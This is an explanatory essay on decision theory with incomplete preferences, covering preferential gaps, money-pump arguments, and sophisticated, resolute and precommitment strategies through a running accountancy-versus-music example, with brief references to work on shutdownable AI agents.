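# Dynamic choice with incomplete preferences: precommitment, sophisticated choice and resolute choice

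## What is a preferential gap?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. It usually starts from the agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* roughly defines preferring one option to another as taking the first to be more desirable or choice-worthy. The standard theory also assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences has at least one pair of options where it prefers neither but doesn't consider them equally good.

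This causes little trouble in a single choice. It can cause more when the agent chooses in several steps, which is the subject of dynamic choice theory. Each step can seem reasonable on its own, yet together the steps can leave the agent with something worse than it could have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* treats options that resist comparison as one source of such problems, alongside impatience and circular preferences. Philosophers and economists have proposed several remedies. The agent can predict its later choices and allow for them (sophisticated choice), make a plan and carry it out because that was the plan (resolute choice), or act early to restrict its later options (precommitment). How well these remedies work for an agent with incomplete preferences depends on what exactly such preferences are.

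### An accountant or a musician

Suppose an agent has to choose between A, a career in accountancy that pays $60,000 a year, and B, a career in music. After some thought the agent prefers neither. Now let A+ be the same career as A at $61,000, and A− the same career at $59,000. The agent prefers higher pay, so it prefers A+ to A and A to A−. But even with the extra $1,000, it does not prefer A+ to B. The philosopher Joseph Raz used a similar pair in 1986, a lawyer's career and a clarinettist's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* treats this pair as the model for many later examples.

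Decision theorists usually define the possible attitudes to a pair of options in terms of weak preference. An agent weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≿ Y, if the agent likes X at least as much as Y. The definitions of indifference and of a preferential gap below come from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends the axioms of standard expected utility theory.

- The agent *strictly prefers* X to Y (X ≻ Y) if X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not.
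- It is *indifferent* between X and Y (X ∼ Y) if both hold.
- It has a *preferential gap* between X and Y (X ∥ Y) if neither holds.

An agent with a preferential gap between two options has no strict preference between them, just like an agent who is indifferent, but the two agents respond differently to a small improvement in one option. Gustafsson points out that without some further difference of this kind, replacing every indifference in a well-behaved set of preferences with a gap would change nothing in practice.

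Suppose the agent is indifferent between A and B. Then A ≿ B, and since A+ ≿ A, transitivity implies A+ ≿ B. If B ≿ A+ also held, then A ≿ B and B ≿ A+ would together imply A ≿ A+, which contradicts the agent's strict preference for A+ over A. So an agent that is indifferent between A and B must strictly prefer A+ to B. The agent in the example does not, so it is not indifferent. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem*, which proposes designing artificial agents with incomplete preferences, illustrates indifference with two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills. If a fourth bill is added to either envelope, you will prefer that one.

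The literature calls a slightly better version of an option a sweetening and a slightly worse version a souring. A gap remains after at least some of these changes, but not necessarily all. For example, the agent may well prefer accountancy at $200,000 a year. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) calls preferences like these locally incomplete, and contrasts them with globally incomplete preferences, where no improvement would produce a preference. He gives the example of having no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. Adding chocolate chips to the mint does not change that, but adding raisins would make him prefer the pistachio.

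Two options can differ in kind without there being a preferential gap between them. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) compares a bundle of three apples and four oranges with a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. A consumer may be exactly indifferent between the two bundles or may have a gap between them, depending only on the consumer's preferences.

### What the agent may choose, and what it does choose

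If no option is at least as good as all the others, the agent cannot choose the best one. The usual substitute rule is maximality. An option is maximal if the agent strictly prefers no other available option to it, and the agent may choose any maximal option but no others.

When the options are A and B, both are maximal. If A+ is added, A is no longer maximal, because the agent prefers A+ to it, but B still is. An option is *permissible* if the rule allows it, and *mandatory* if the rule allows nothing else. So A+ is mandatory in a choice between A+ and A, while both options are permissible in a choice between A+ and B. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* describes another way to detect a gap. If improving one of the permissible options leaves the set of permissible options the same, the agent has a gap between them.

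Whether an option is permissible depends on what else is available. The agent may choose A− when the only other option is B, but not when A is also available. This is harmless if the agent chooses only once, but it matters when the agent's own earlier choice made A unavailable.

Not everyone accepts the rule in full. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley argues that an agent sometimes ought not to take a maximal option if they have already acted in favour of another. Gustafsson disputes the wording. He thinks that when there is a gap, neither option is strictly speaking permitted, but neither is irrational. He adds that the difference does not matter for his purposes. It matters little here too, since the agent can take either option without fault whether the options are permitted or merely not irrational.

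The rule also doesn't determine which permissible option the agent will take. An agent with a gap between A and B might toss a coin or follow a whim. Some writers define a missing preference by how the agent chooses. For Thornley, an agent lacks a preference between two options when it chooses between them stochastically, sometimes taking one and sometimes the other. He attributes a rival definition to John Wentworth and others, on which the agent sticks with whatever it already has. Thornley objects that some choices have no obvious status quo. The two kinds of agent also behave differently over a series of offers, because the second kind gives up what it holds only for something it strictly prefers.

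### Several utility functions instead of one

An agent with complete and otherwise orderly preferences can be modelled with a utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. No single function can do this for the accountant and the musician. If a missing preference meant equal numbers, A and B would have the same number, and so would A+ and B. A+ and A would then have the same number too, but A+ needs a higher number because the agent prefers it to A.

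The standard fix, as Hill (2016) describes it, is to drop completeness, keep the other axioms, and replace the single function with a set of functions. The agent weakly prefers X to Y only if X scores at least as high as Y on every function in the set. The example needs only two functions. Both give accountancy one point per $1,000 of pay, but they assign different values to music.

| Option | First function | Second function |
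|---|---|---|
| A+ (accountancy, $61,000) | 61 | 61 |
| A (accountancy, $60,000) | 60 | 60 |
| A− (accountancy, $59,000) | 59 | 59 |
| B (music) | 50 | 70 |

The agent prefers A+ to A and A to A−, because both functions rank them in that order. The functions disagree about how each of these accountancy careers compares with B, so the agent has a preferential gap between each of them and B. In the table, accountancy scores higher than music on both functions if it pays more than $70,000, and lower on both if it pays less than $50,000. If the salary changes but stays between those figures, the agent still has a gap.

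The same method extends to lotteries, where the agent does not know which outcome it will get. Each function gives a lottery an expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' scores weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin toss between A and B has an expected utility of 55 on the first function and 65 on the second. A scores 60 on both, so the agent also has a preferential gap between the toss and A. If A+ replaces A in the toss, the expected utilities rise to 55.5 and 65.5, so the agent prefers the new toss to the original.

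Robert Aumann began the search for a theory of this kind in 1962. Gustafsson recounts one of Aumann's examples, in which someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when coffee is very likely, and prefers the lottery when coffee is unlikely. There may be no exact probability at which the two are equally good, and the person may instead have a preferential gap over a whole range of probabilities. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, later proved that if a preference over lotteries satisfies the standard axioms other than completeness, and the set of prizes is a compact metric space, then some set of utility functions represents the preference in the way just described. They also showed that this set is unique in a well-defined sense.

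Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, suggest that a set of utility functions can express a lack of confidence in one's own tastes, perhaps because one hasn't had time to think them through. Each function in the table also gives a complete ordering that keeps all of the agent's strict preferences and fills the gaps, which decision theorists call a completion. In the example, the first function ranks every accountancy career above music, and the second ranks music above all of them.

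On another interpretation of the example, the agent's preferences are complete but it is indeterminate which complete ordering they form. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, treats both interpretations as standard and argues that whether one well-known argument for transitive preferences succeeds depends on which interpretation is correct. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, proposes that two such careers can be comparable by a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". For problems of choice over time, the example's structure matters more than its label, and all of these views start from the observation that a small raise does not settle the choice.

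### Trees, plans and ways of choosing

A decision tree is a diagram of a choice with several steps. At a choice node, the agent selects a branch. At a chance node, something outside the agent's control determines the branch, with some probability for each. Every path through the tree ends in an outcome.

Here is a small decision tree for the running example. On Monday the agent holds an offer of A and can exchange it for B. If it keeps A, it has no further choices. If it takes B, then on Tuesday it can exchange B for A−. The agent knows all this on Monday, and its preferences do not change.

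A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node it can reach. This tree has three plans: keep A, exchange once and keep B, or exchange twice and end with A−. The plan to keep A doesn't need to cover Tuesday's choice, because an agent that follows it never reaches that choice. If the second offer depended on chance, such as whether the accountancy firm still had a vacancy, the tree would have a chance node between the two days. Exchanging whenever possible would then result in a lottery between A− and B.

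In the simple tree, the plan to exchange twice is dominated because it results in A−, and the agent strictly prefers A, the result of another available plan. A series of offers that leads an agent to such a result is a money pump. Whether the agent ends up with A− depends on how it chooses.

A *myopic* chooser judges each offer as if it were the only one. On Monday it may exchange A for B, because it has a preferential gap between them. On Tuesday it may exchange B for A− for the same reason.

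The *naive* chooser does look ahead on Monday. It compares the results of all three plans, rules out A−, and adopts a plan for A or for B. But it does not ask whether it will keep to that plan. If it sets out for B, it reconsiders its remaining options on Tuesday, and by then A− is permissible.

Prediction distinguishes the *sophisticated* chooser, which starts from the end of the decision tree, works out what it would choose on Tuesday, and uses that to decide on Monday. This procedure is called backward induction. When a preferential gap leaves Tuesday's choice open, backward induction needs a further rule for predicting that choice.

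A *resolute* chooser adopts a plan on Monday and follows it on Tuesday because it adopted that plan. If the plan was to exchange once and keep B, the chooser turns down A− on Tuesday, even though it does not prefer B to A− and would have been free to choose either without a plan.

Precommitment changes the decision tree. Suppose that on Monday the agent can also sign a contract with an orchestra that rules out any return to accountancy. This adds a branch that leads to B with no choice on Tuesday, or to a slightly worse version of B if signing costs something. An agent that signs can't take A− on Tuesday, whereas a resolute chooser could take it but doesn't. A milder contract might leave Tuesday's offer open but attach a penalty to accepting it. Any penalty would require an agent that was indifferent between B and A− to keep B, but a small penalty would still leave an agent with a preferential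 gap free to choose either. On the figures in the table, the penalty would have to cut the accountancy salary from $59,000 to $50,000 before the agent preferred to stay in music.

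## What goes wrong when each offer is judged on its own?

The career example contains a money pump. The agent can exchange accountancy (A) for music (B) on Monday, then music for slightly worse-paid accountancy (A−) on Tuesday. Gustafsson credits this decision tree to Ruth Chang, who described it in 1997. It is a single-souring tree because the last offer is a souring (a slightly worse version) of what the agent had at the start.

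Suppose instead that Tuesday's offer is A+, accountancy at $61,000, and everything else stays the same. This is a single-sweetening tree. The agent can still reach Tuesday's offer only by giving up A for B on Monday, but exchanging twice now earns it a raise. The dominated plan is therefore to keep A, not to exchange twice.

An agent that judges each offer on its own needs a way to choose when it has a preferential gap. It might toss a fair coin between the maximal options, or it might follow the veto rule and keep what it has unless it strictly prefers the offer.

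| | Single-souring tree | Single-sweetening tree |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss: final result | A 1/2, B 1/4, A− 1/4 | A 1/2, B 1/4, A+ 1/4 |
| Coin toss: chance of a dominated result | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Veto rule: final result | A | A |
| Veto rule: chance of a dominated result | 0 | 1 |

### Tossing a coin

On Monday A and B are both maximal, so the coin-tossing agent keeps A half the time. If it takes B, it tosses the coin again on Tuesday, because it has a gap between B and A− and between B and A+. B is never a dominated result, because the agent doesn't prefer any outcome in either tree to B.

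In the sweetening tree, nobody takes money from the agent, but it can get the dominated result of keeping A when it could have had a raise. An agent that is indifferent between A and B and tosses a coin on Monday gets that result equally often, since it also keeps A half of the time. In the souring tree, however, an indifferent agent always refuses Tuesday's offer because it strictly prefers B to A−. So among agents that judge each offer on its own, only the loss in the souring tree is unique to those with gaps.

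*Randomization vs. selection* (Danan 2010) gives a more general result of this kind. An agent that systematically randomises between options it cannot compare can lose money over a chain of decisions, but it can avoid the loss by deliberately selecting one of the options instead. When the agent is indifferent between the options, randomising leaves it no worse off than deliberate selection.

A one-in-four chance of losing $1,000 a year becomes almost certain if an exploiter repeats each offer until the coin falls the right way. Once the agent has ended up with A−, the exploiter could start again from there. On the figures used earlier, the agent strictly prefers music to accountancy paying less than $50,000 a year, so these exchanges cannot push its salary below that. But if the exploiter also makes the music career slightly worse each round, the range of salaries that the agent cannot compare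 with music moves down too, and the losses have no such limit.

### Keeping what one has

The veto rule comes from Wentworth's *Why Subagents?*, which describes a committee ordering pizza. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other topping. Any change to the order needs both votes. The committee won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one or the reverse, but it would swap either for a pizza with both toppings. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, and that nobody can exploit the pizza committee.

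The two utility functions from the career example can serve as the two members. The first gives A 60 points and B 50, so the first member vetoes Monday's exchange. The agent keeps A, never reaches Tuesday's choice, and is therefore safe in the souring tree.

The rule is also safe more generally, because an agent that follows it gives something up only for something it strictly prefers. If its strict preferences are transitive, it therefore ends up with either what it had at the start or something it strictly prefers to that. Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, study a similar standard, which requires only that the agent judge what it chooses at least as good as some reference option, such as the status quo.

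That standard measures the result only against the starting point, not against the other outcomes the agent could have reached. In the sweetening tree, the first member casts the same veto on Monday, so the agent keeps A. Yet both members give A+ 61 points and A only 60, and would have voted for A+ if someone had offered it directly. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) raises this objection to Wentworth's rule. The agent with the veto rule never gets the raise, while the coin-tossing agent gets it a quarter of the time.

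Economists had defended a preference for the status quo well before this. Truman Bewley built such an "inertia assumption" into his 1986 work on decisions under uncertainty, which Danan cites. Much of the later discussion concerns actual consumers, who tend to hold on to what they have. Behavioural economists usually explain this by assuming that people's preferences change with what they own. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person with different possessions as several agents, which makes it impossible to say whether a decision made the person better or worse off.

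Mandler instead proposes that the preferences stay the same but are incomplete. Someone who refuses to swap A for B, and would also have refused to swap B for A, need not have changed their preferences. He concludes that keeping the status quo is consistent with self-interest, and he sees no reason why this behaviour should not persist. Gerasimou (2015) builds a formal model along similar lines, which explains both status quo bias and why people postpone choices using a single preference relation that does not depend on what the agent currently holds. If that relation is complete, the model reduces to ordinary rational choice.

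The veto rule can make an agent's choices look cyclic even when its preferences are not. The agent refuses B when it holds A, refuses A+ when it holds B, and accepts A+ when it holds A. If each choice revealed a strict preference, the agent would prefer A to B, B to A+, and A+ to A. In fact it has only the last of these preferences, and the other two choices come from preference gaps. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, holds that intransitive choice can be rational when preferences are incomplete. Handfield's *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* applies the same idea to Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels's claim that "better than" is not transitive. Handfield replies that rational agents may regard some of the options as incommensurate, and that sticking with the status quo is then a reasonable heuristic.

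These authors make a good case that an agent can keep what it has without being confused or inconsistent. But the sweetening tree counts against Mandler's claim that the agent has no reason to change this habit. An agent that knows on Monday about Tuesday's raise has an obvious reason to give up A.

### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson thinks the trouble lies in the preferences themselves. He argues that rationality requires complete preferences, and the agent in his argument knows all the offers in advance and looks ahead.

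He calls a money pump *forcing* if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step, and *non-forcing* if no step is irrational but the agent could also rationally refuse at some point. The single-souring tree seems to be a non-forcing pump, since the agent can keep A on Monday or B on Tuesday without acting against any preference. Gustafsson grants that this makes it a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may end up merely swapping B for A. He therefore looks for a forcing pump, and begins by arguing that the agent must not take Monday's exchange. This part of the argument has four main premises.

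- *Unexploitability*: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
- *Rational decomposition*: if a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- *Decision-tree separability*: whether a choice is rational does not depend on parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach.
- *Future-choice independence*: whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later, although it may depend on what the agent expects to choose.

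Suppose the agent exchanges twice and ends up with A−. By unexploitability, the sequence is irrational. (Gustafsson's premise is slightly broader and also covers cases where A is not the status quo.) If the agent's preferences are not irrational, then by rational decomposition either Monday's choice or Tuesday's choice was irrational. Tuesday's choice was between B and A−, and the agent does not prefer B. By separability, it makes no difference that A was once available, so Tuesday's choice was not irrational. Monday's choice therefore was. By future-choice independence, Monday's exchange would have been just as irrational if the agent had gone on to keep B.

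Gustafsson generalizes this into a rule of precaution. If you can have X now, and the alternative is a later choice between X− and something you don't prefer to X−, the rule requires you to take X. An agent that follows it keeps A in the single-souring tree and so loses nothing.

The rule does not always help. In a tree that Gustafsson attributes to Peter Hammond, the agent gets a bad offer whatever it does on Monday. If it takes B, it is next offered A−, and if it keeps A, it is next offered B−, a slightly worse career in music. An agent that decides by coin toss gets a dominated result half of the time. But this pump is also non-forcing, and the exploiter may again have only swapped one career for the other.

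In Gustafsson's forcing pump, the rule of precaution works against the agent. The agent starts with A and receives up to four offers, which stop as soon as it accepts one. A−− is accountancy at $58,000.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| First | It gets A− | It receives the second offer |
| Second | It gets A−− | It receives the third offer |
| Third | It gets B | It receives the fourth offer |
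| Fourth | It gets B− | It keeps A |

The agent can keep its $60,000 by declining all four offers. To see what it will do instead, start from the end.

1. At the fourth offer, the agent has a gap between B− and A, so it might choose either.
2. At the third offer, it can have B now or face a later choice between B− and A. Since it does not prefer A to B−, the rule of precaution tells it to take B.
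3. At the second offer, it can have A−− now, or decline and then take B. It has a gap between these, so it might do either.
4. At the first offer, it can have A− now or face a later choice that amounts to A−− or B. Since it does not prefer B to A−−, the rule of precaution tells it to take A−.

So the agent must accept the first offer, and it ends up with $59,000 when it could have kept $60,000. Gustafsson adds that if the gaps in the agent's preferences persist despite small differences in money, an exploiter can combine many such rounds and charge a large sum upfront to go away.

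Gustafsson needs three more premises to get from this tree to completeness. The fourth offer works only if the agent's gap survives a slight souring of music as well as of accountancy, so he assumes that a gap that survives some souring of one option also survives some souring of the other. He also assumes that the four offers are possible, though not that they are likely. Finally, he holds that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation. Otherwise, he says, whether you are rational could depend on luck.

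Gustafsson argues that complete preferences don't require an opinion about every possible pair of options, which nobody has, because a preference is only a disposition to rank two options if you were to compare them. Similarly, a calculator doesn't store every sum, but it can work out any sum you enter. This makes completeness less demanding, but someone who has thought hard about accountancy and music and still can't rank them lacks even that disposition.

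### Which premise to give up

Wlodek Rabinowicz has proposed a counterexample to rational decomposition, which the two utility functions can illustrate. The second function supports Monday's exchange, since it gives B 70 points and A 60. The first supports Tuesday's, since it gives A− 59 points and B 50. Although each exchange has the support of one function, both functions rank A above A−, so the two exchanges together are irrational. Gustafsson replies that the example assumes myopic choice. It can avoid that assumption if the agent wrongly expects on Monday to keep B. Even then, he says, a requirement that applies only to the whole sequence never steers the agent away from completing it, because the agent does nothing wrong at any single moment.

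One could say that the agent goes wrong on Tuesday, when it accepts A− after giving up A. This view is compatible with rational decomposition but contradicts separability. Gustafsson argues that by Tuesday the lost chance of A is a sunk cost. The agent is choosing between B and A−, and it prefers neither to the other.

A similar dispute arises if the agent is certain on Monday that it will keep B, perhaps because it always breaks ties in favour of music. Taking B on Monday then seems harmless. Gustafsson points out that none of his premises depends on how certain the agent is, so they still imply that the exchange is irrational. He thinks the objection would work only if departing from the tie-breaking habit on Tuesday were irrational, and separability implies that it isn't. He is right about what the premises imply, but the implication is hard to accept because the agent knows it will end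 up with B and has no objection to B.

Thornley rejects separability, at least as a claim about how advanced artificial agents will behave. Whereas Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, Thornley asks whether such agents will in fact have complete preferences, so he needs to show only that they might take their past choices into account. An agent could, for instance, refuse anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Thornley argues that such an agent is also immune to the forcing pump, because it does not accept the reasoning behind the rule of precaution. Gustafsson regards this as a form of resolute choice and argues against it separately.

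Taking past choices into account need not be a mistake. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) uses incomplete preferences to explain several supposed anomalies of human decision making, including the sunk cost effect and status quo maintenance. An agent that clearly prefers one of its remaining options doesn't need to consider the options it gave up. But if it has a gap between the remaining options, its preferences leave the choice open, and remembering what it gave up can keep it from a loss without making it act against any preference.

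### Is permission to do worse a defect?

Even if one rejects the forcing pump, an agent in the single-souring tree can still take a loss, though nothing forces it to, and one might think that is bad enough. An agent that may choose any maximal option at each step can end up with A− without ever breaking its own rule. If a thousand agents each toss a coin at every choice in this tree, about 250 will end up with A−, and all of them could have kept A.

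But the permission depends on how the agent chooses as well as on its preferences. An agent with the same preferences never gets A− if it follows the veto rule. And a permission to do worse doesn't always show that the preferences are at fault. The indifferent agent in the sweetening tree is also permitted to keep A and miss the raise if it judges Monday's offer on its own. The natural diagnosis is that it should have looked ahead, and hardly anyone would conclude that indifference is irrational.

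Levy argues in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that exploitation is only a symptom of what is wrong with cyclic preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A cannot settle on any of the three, because they always prefer another, even if no one ever exploits them. An agent with a gap, by contrast, can settle on A or B in the souring tree, and on B or A+ in the sweetening tree, without preferring any available alternative to its choice.

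So we have good reason not to treat "choose any maximal option" as sufficient guidance for a series of offers, since it permits the agent to do worse. That permission is a poor reason to call the agent's preferences irrational, though. The obvious remedy is to look ahead. This works well for the indifferent agent, which can predict on Monday that it will take A+ on Tuesday because it will prefer A+ to B. But an agent with a gap between B and A+ cannot predict its choice from its preferences.

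## How does sophisticated choice handle gaps?

With complete preferences, a sophisticated chooser needs only two steps of backward induction in the career example. Suppose an agent has only the first of the two utility functions used earlier, which gives A 60 points, A− 59 and B 50. In the single-souring tree, the agent first considers what it would do on Tuesday if it held B. It would exchange B for A−. Exchanging A on Monday would therefore lead to A−, so the agent keeps A. An agent with only the second function, which gives B 70 points, would keep B on Tuesday, so it exchanges A for B on Monday.

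Larger trees work the same way. The agent finds the best move at each of the last choice nodes, assumes that it would make those moves, and works back one node at a time to the start. So a plan can be available in the tree without being feasible. Rabinowicz (1995), in the Swedish article *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, counts a plan as feasible only if the agent can expect to complete it once it has started. The sophisticated chooser picks the best feasible plan. On Rabinowicz's account, it has no reason to regret passing up a plan with a better result if it would not complete that plan.

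Foresight of this kind can change what an agent does. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz considers an agent with cyclic preferences. It holds P but prefers Q to P, R to Q, and P to R, and would pay a small fee for each exchange. An exploiter offers Q, then R, then P again, and leaves as soon as the agent refuses. A myopic agent accepts all three offers and ends up with P again, having paid three fees. A sophisticated agent sees that it would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would also leave it with P and three fees paid. It would rather keep Q, so it accepts the first offer and refuses the second.

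However, if the exploiter repeats every refused offer and makes three offers in total, backward induction leads the same agent to accept all of them. The agent knows that it will accept every later offer, so refusing now would leave it one exchange behind, and it always prefers to be one exchange ahead.

Backward induction also has a well-known difficulty of its own. It assumes that the agent would still trust its future rationality at nodes it could reach only by choosing irrationally. This difficulty does not arise in the two-day trees, because Tuesday's choice is the last one and, as Rabinowicz points out, what is rational at the last node does not depend on expectations about later choices.

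### Where the calculation stops

If the agent has both utility functions again, B and A− are both maximal on Tuesday, so its preferences don't determine which it would choose. On Monday, it can't compare keeping A with exchanging it, because it doesn't know what it would end up with. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* notes that backward induction is undefined in such cases, and also when the agent is indifferent.

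Ties cause no problem for an agent that maximises expected utility with a single utility function. Suppose it is indifferent on Tuesday between two options worth 55 points each. Whichever it takes, exchanging on Monday is worth 55 points, which it can compare with the 60 points for A. But if an agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between A and B, whether it should exchange on Monday depends on a Tuesday choice that its preferences leave open.

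Economists often describe sophisticated choice as a game between a person's successive selves. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, use the example of Alice, whose choice this week takes into account what she will want next week. In their model of consumption, each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, so next week's Alice always has exactly one best choice. An agent with gaps in their preferences can't assume that their later self will have exactly one best choice.

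### Putting a probability on the later choice

The agent could treat its own choice on Tuesday like a chance event. Let q be the probability it assigns on Monday to taking A− on Tuesday if it exchanges A for B. Exchanging is then a lottery that yields A− with probability q and B with probability 1 − q. The lottery's expected utility is 50 + 9q on the first function and 70 − 11q on the second, while A has utility 60 on both.

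| Probability q of taking A− | First function | Second function | Monday's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70 | Either is permissible |
| 1/2 | 54.5 | 64.5 | Either is permissible |
| 10/11 | 58.2 | 60 | Keeping A is mandatory |
| 1 | 59 | 59 | Keeping A is mandatory |

If the agent is certain that it will take A−, it must keep A. On these figures it must also keep A whenever q is at least 10/11, because the lottery is then no better than A on the second function and worse on the first. Below 10/11, there is a gap between the lottery and A, so the agent may exchange. The threshold rises with music's score on the second function. If B scored 160 points instead of 70, the threshold would be 100/101.

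The sweetening tree is a mirror image. If q is now the probability of taking A+, exchanging scores 50 + 11q on the first function and 70 − 9q on the second. Exchanging becomes mandatory when q reaches 10/11. Below that, the agent may still keep A and miss the raise that A+ offers.

So foresight does not help an agent that tosses a fair coin whenever it has a gap. On Monday it predicts that q is 1/2, finds both options permissible and tosses the coin. Its chance of a dominated result is the same as when it judged each offer on its own.

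The agent can see that it would do better to toss a coin between A and B on Monday and keep whatever it got. That plan would score 55 and 65, compared with 54.5 and 65.5 − 1 = 64.5 for exchanging and tossing on Tuesday. But it is feasible only if the agent can count on itself to keep B.

It is also unclear how the agent should set q. For ties, Rabinowicz describes a version of backward induction in which the agent treats equally good moves as equally likely. With a gap, the agent has less reason to pick equal probabilities, since the options are not equally good. The agent might look at its record, and if it has taken the accountancy job in nine out of ten similar cases, 0.9 is a sensible estimate. An agent that follows the veto rule knows that it will keep B, so its q is 0 in both trees. In the sweetening tree, it may keep A on Monday because it knows that it would refuse the raise on Tuesday.

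Rabinowicz's defence of sophisticated choice would apply here too, since the plan to get the raise isn't feasible for this agent, but it is less convincing in this case. An agent whose strict preferences rule out a plan would have to act against them to complete it. Here only a habit rules the plan out, and the agent could drop the habit without acting against any preference.

### Considering every result it might reach

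An agent without a probability for its later choice can still list the results it might reach, as it does under the rule of precaution. Gustafsson also discusses another rule, which he calls self-regulation and attributes to Arif Ahmed. Roughly, the agent should avoid any option that might lead, through permissible choices, to a result it would not pick in a direct choice among the results of all available plans. The agent would not pick A− in a direct choice between A, B and A−. Exchanging on Monday might lead to A−, so self-regulation requires the agent to keep A. In the sweetening tree, the direct choice is between A, B and A+, and the agent would not pick A. Keeping A leads to A, so the agent must exchange.

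Self-regulation therefore avoids the dominated result in both basic trees, however the agent breaks ties. It also avoids the loss in Gustafsson's forcing pump, which offers the agent A−, A−−, B and B− in that order. The agent declines the first two offers because A is still available in the tree, then accepts B because declining might lead to B−. The agent ends up with music (B), which is not dominated.

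Gustafsson discusses self-regulation as a defence of cyclic preferences. He replies that agents who adopt it are still vulnerable to the step-by-step arguments behind his pumps, and says this reply works for all the pumps he relies on. In the forcing pump, the disagreement is about the second offer. An agent that declines A−− will go on to accept B and never get A. A sophisticated chooser would therefore compare A−− only with B, and it has a preferential gap between those two. Self-regulation requires the agent to decline A−− because a plan for A exists, even though the agent won't carry it out. It is hard to see why an agent that ignores infeasible plans elsewhere should take this one into account.

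Self-regulation also has a drawback in the simple souring tree. It forbids the agent to go into music even if the agent is very unlikely to return to accountancy, because a one-in-a-million chance of A− has the same effect as near certainty. In Hammond's tree, a bad offer follows whatever the agent does on Monday, so the agent can't avoid the risk of a dominated result and self-regulation gives it no guidance.

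### Solving the tree once for each tie-break

Rabinowicz proposes splitting the problem into versions. If several moves are equally good at some node, the agent solves the tree once for each of them, assuming each time that it would make that move. A plan is feasible if, in the versions where the agent follows it, every later move in the plan survives backward induction. The agent then picks the feasible plan with the best result. Geir Asheim published a similar idea for games in 1997. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* extends the procedure from ties to gaps.

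Each of the basic trees has two versions.

| | Single-souring tree | Single-sweetening tree |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent would keep B on Tuesday | A or B | A or B |
| If the agent would accept Tuesday's offer | A | A+ |
| After comparing the solutions | A or B | B or A+ |

In the souring tree, the second version rules out A−, because an agent that expects to take A− on Tuesday prefers to keep A on Monday. The agent may then keep A, or exchange it for B and stop. In the sweetening tree, the first version permits A, because an agent that expects to refuse the raise has a gap between A and B. A is ruled out only when the agent compares the two solutions and prefers A+ to A.

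That last comparison would make no sense if Tuesday's choice were a chance event. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can't work out the best plan for rain and the best plan for sunshine and then pick sunshine. The agent in the sweetening tree can pick the second version only because the agent decides whether to accept the raise.

In these two trees, the results match what the naive chooser would aim for on Monday, because no strict preference rules out either move on Tuesday and so every plan is feasible. The two differ when a strict preference does rule out a later move. The naive chooser may then start a plan that it will certainly abandon, while splitting excludes that plan from the beginning. But in some larger trees, splitting alone does not protect an agent with gaps, and *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* combines it with a stricter choice rule.

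### The dispute between Seidenfeld and Rabinowicz

Splitting came out of a dispute about which axiom of expected utility theory to give up. The ordering axiom requires preferences to be complete and transitive. The independence axiom requires that if you prefer one prize to another, you also prefer a lottery with the first prize over an otherwise identical lottery with the second.

Seidenfeld (1988) argued in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”* that it is better to give up ordering than independence. According to an *Editors' Note* to the discussion that followed, he tried to show that dropping independence leads to a kind of incoherence over a sequence of choices, and that Isaac Levi's way of dropping ordering does not. Roughly, Levi's rule lets an agent choose any option that is best on at least one utility function the agent considers permissible. In the two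 career trees, it allows the same choices as maximality. Edward McClennen preferred to give up independence, and Peter Hammond opposed giving up either.

Rabinowicz illustrates Seidenfeld's charge with an agent that prefers a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These preferences violate independence, because a 10% chance of $5 million is equivalent to an 11% chance of getting the gamble.

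Suppose an agent gets nothing unless a random event with an 11% chance happens. If it happens, the agent can choose between $1 million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If the agent pays a small fee beforehand, the choice will instead be between the gamble and nothing. A sophisticated agent knows that it would take the $1 million if it didn't pay. Before the event, it prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, so it pays the fee.

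Now replace the gamble in the second case with a sum of money that the agent likes equally well, perhaps $600,000 or $700,000. Paying the fee would then get the agent only an 11% chance of that sum, which is worse than an 11% chance of $1 million, so the agent no longer pays the fee. Replacing an option with an equally good one has made an acceptable plan unacceptable. Seidenfeld held that this never happens with coherent agents, a principle he called dynamic substitution.

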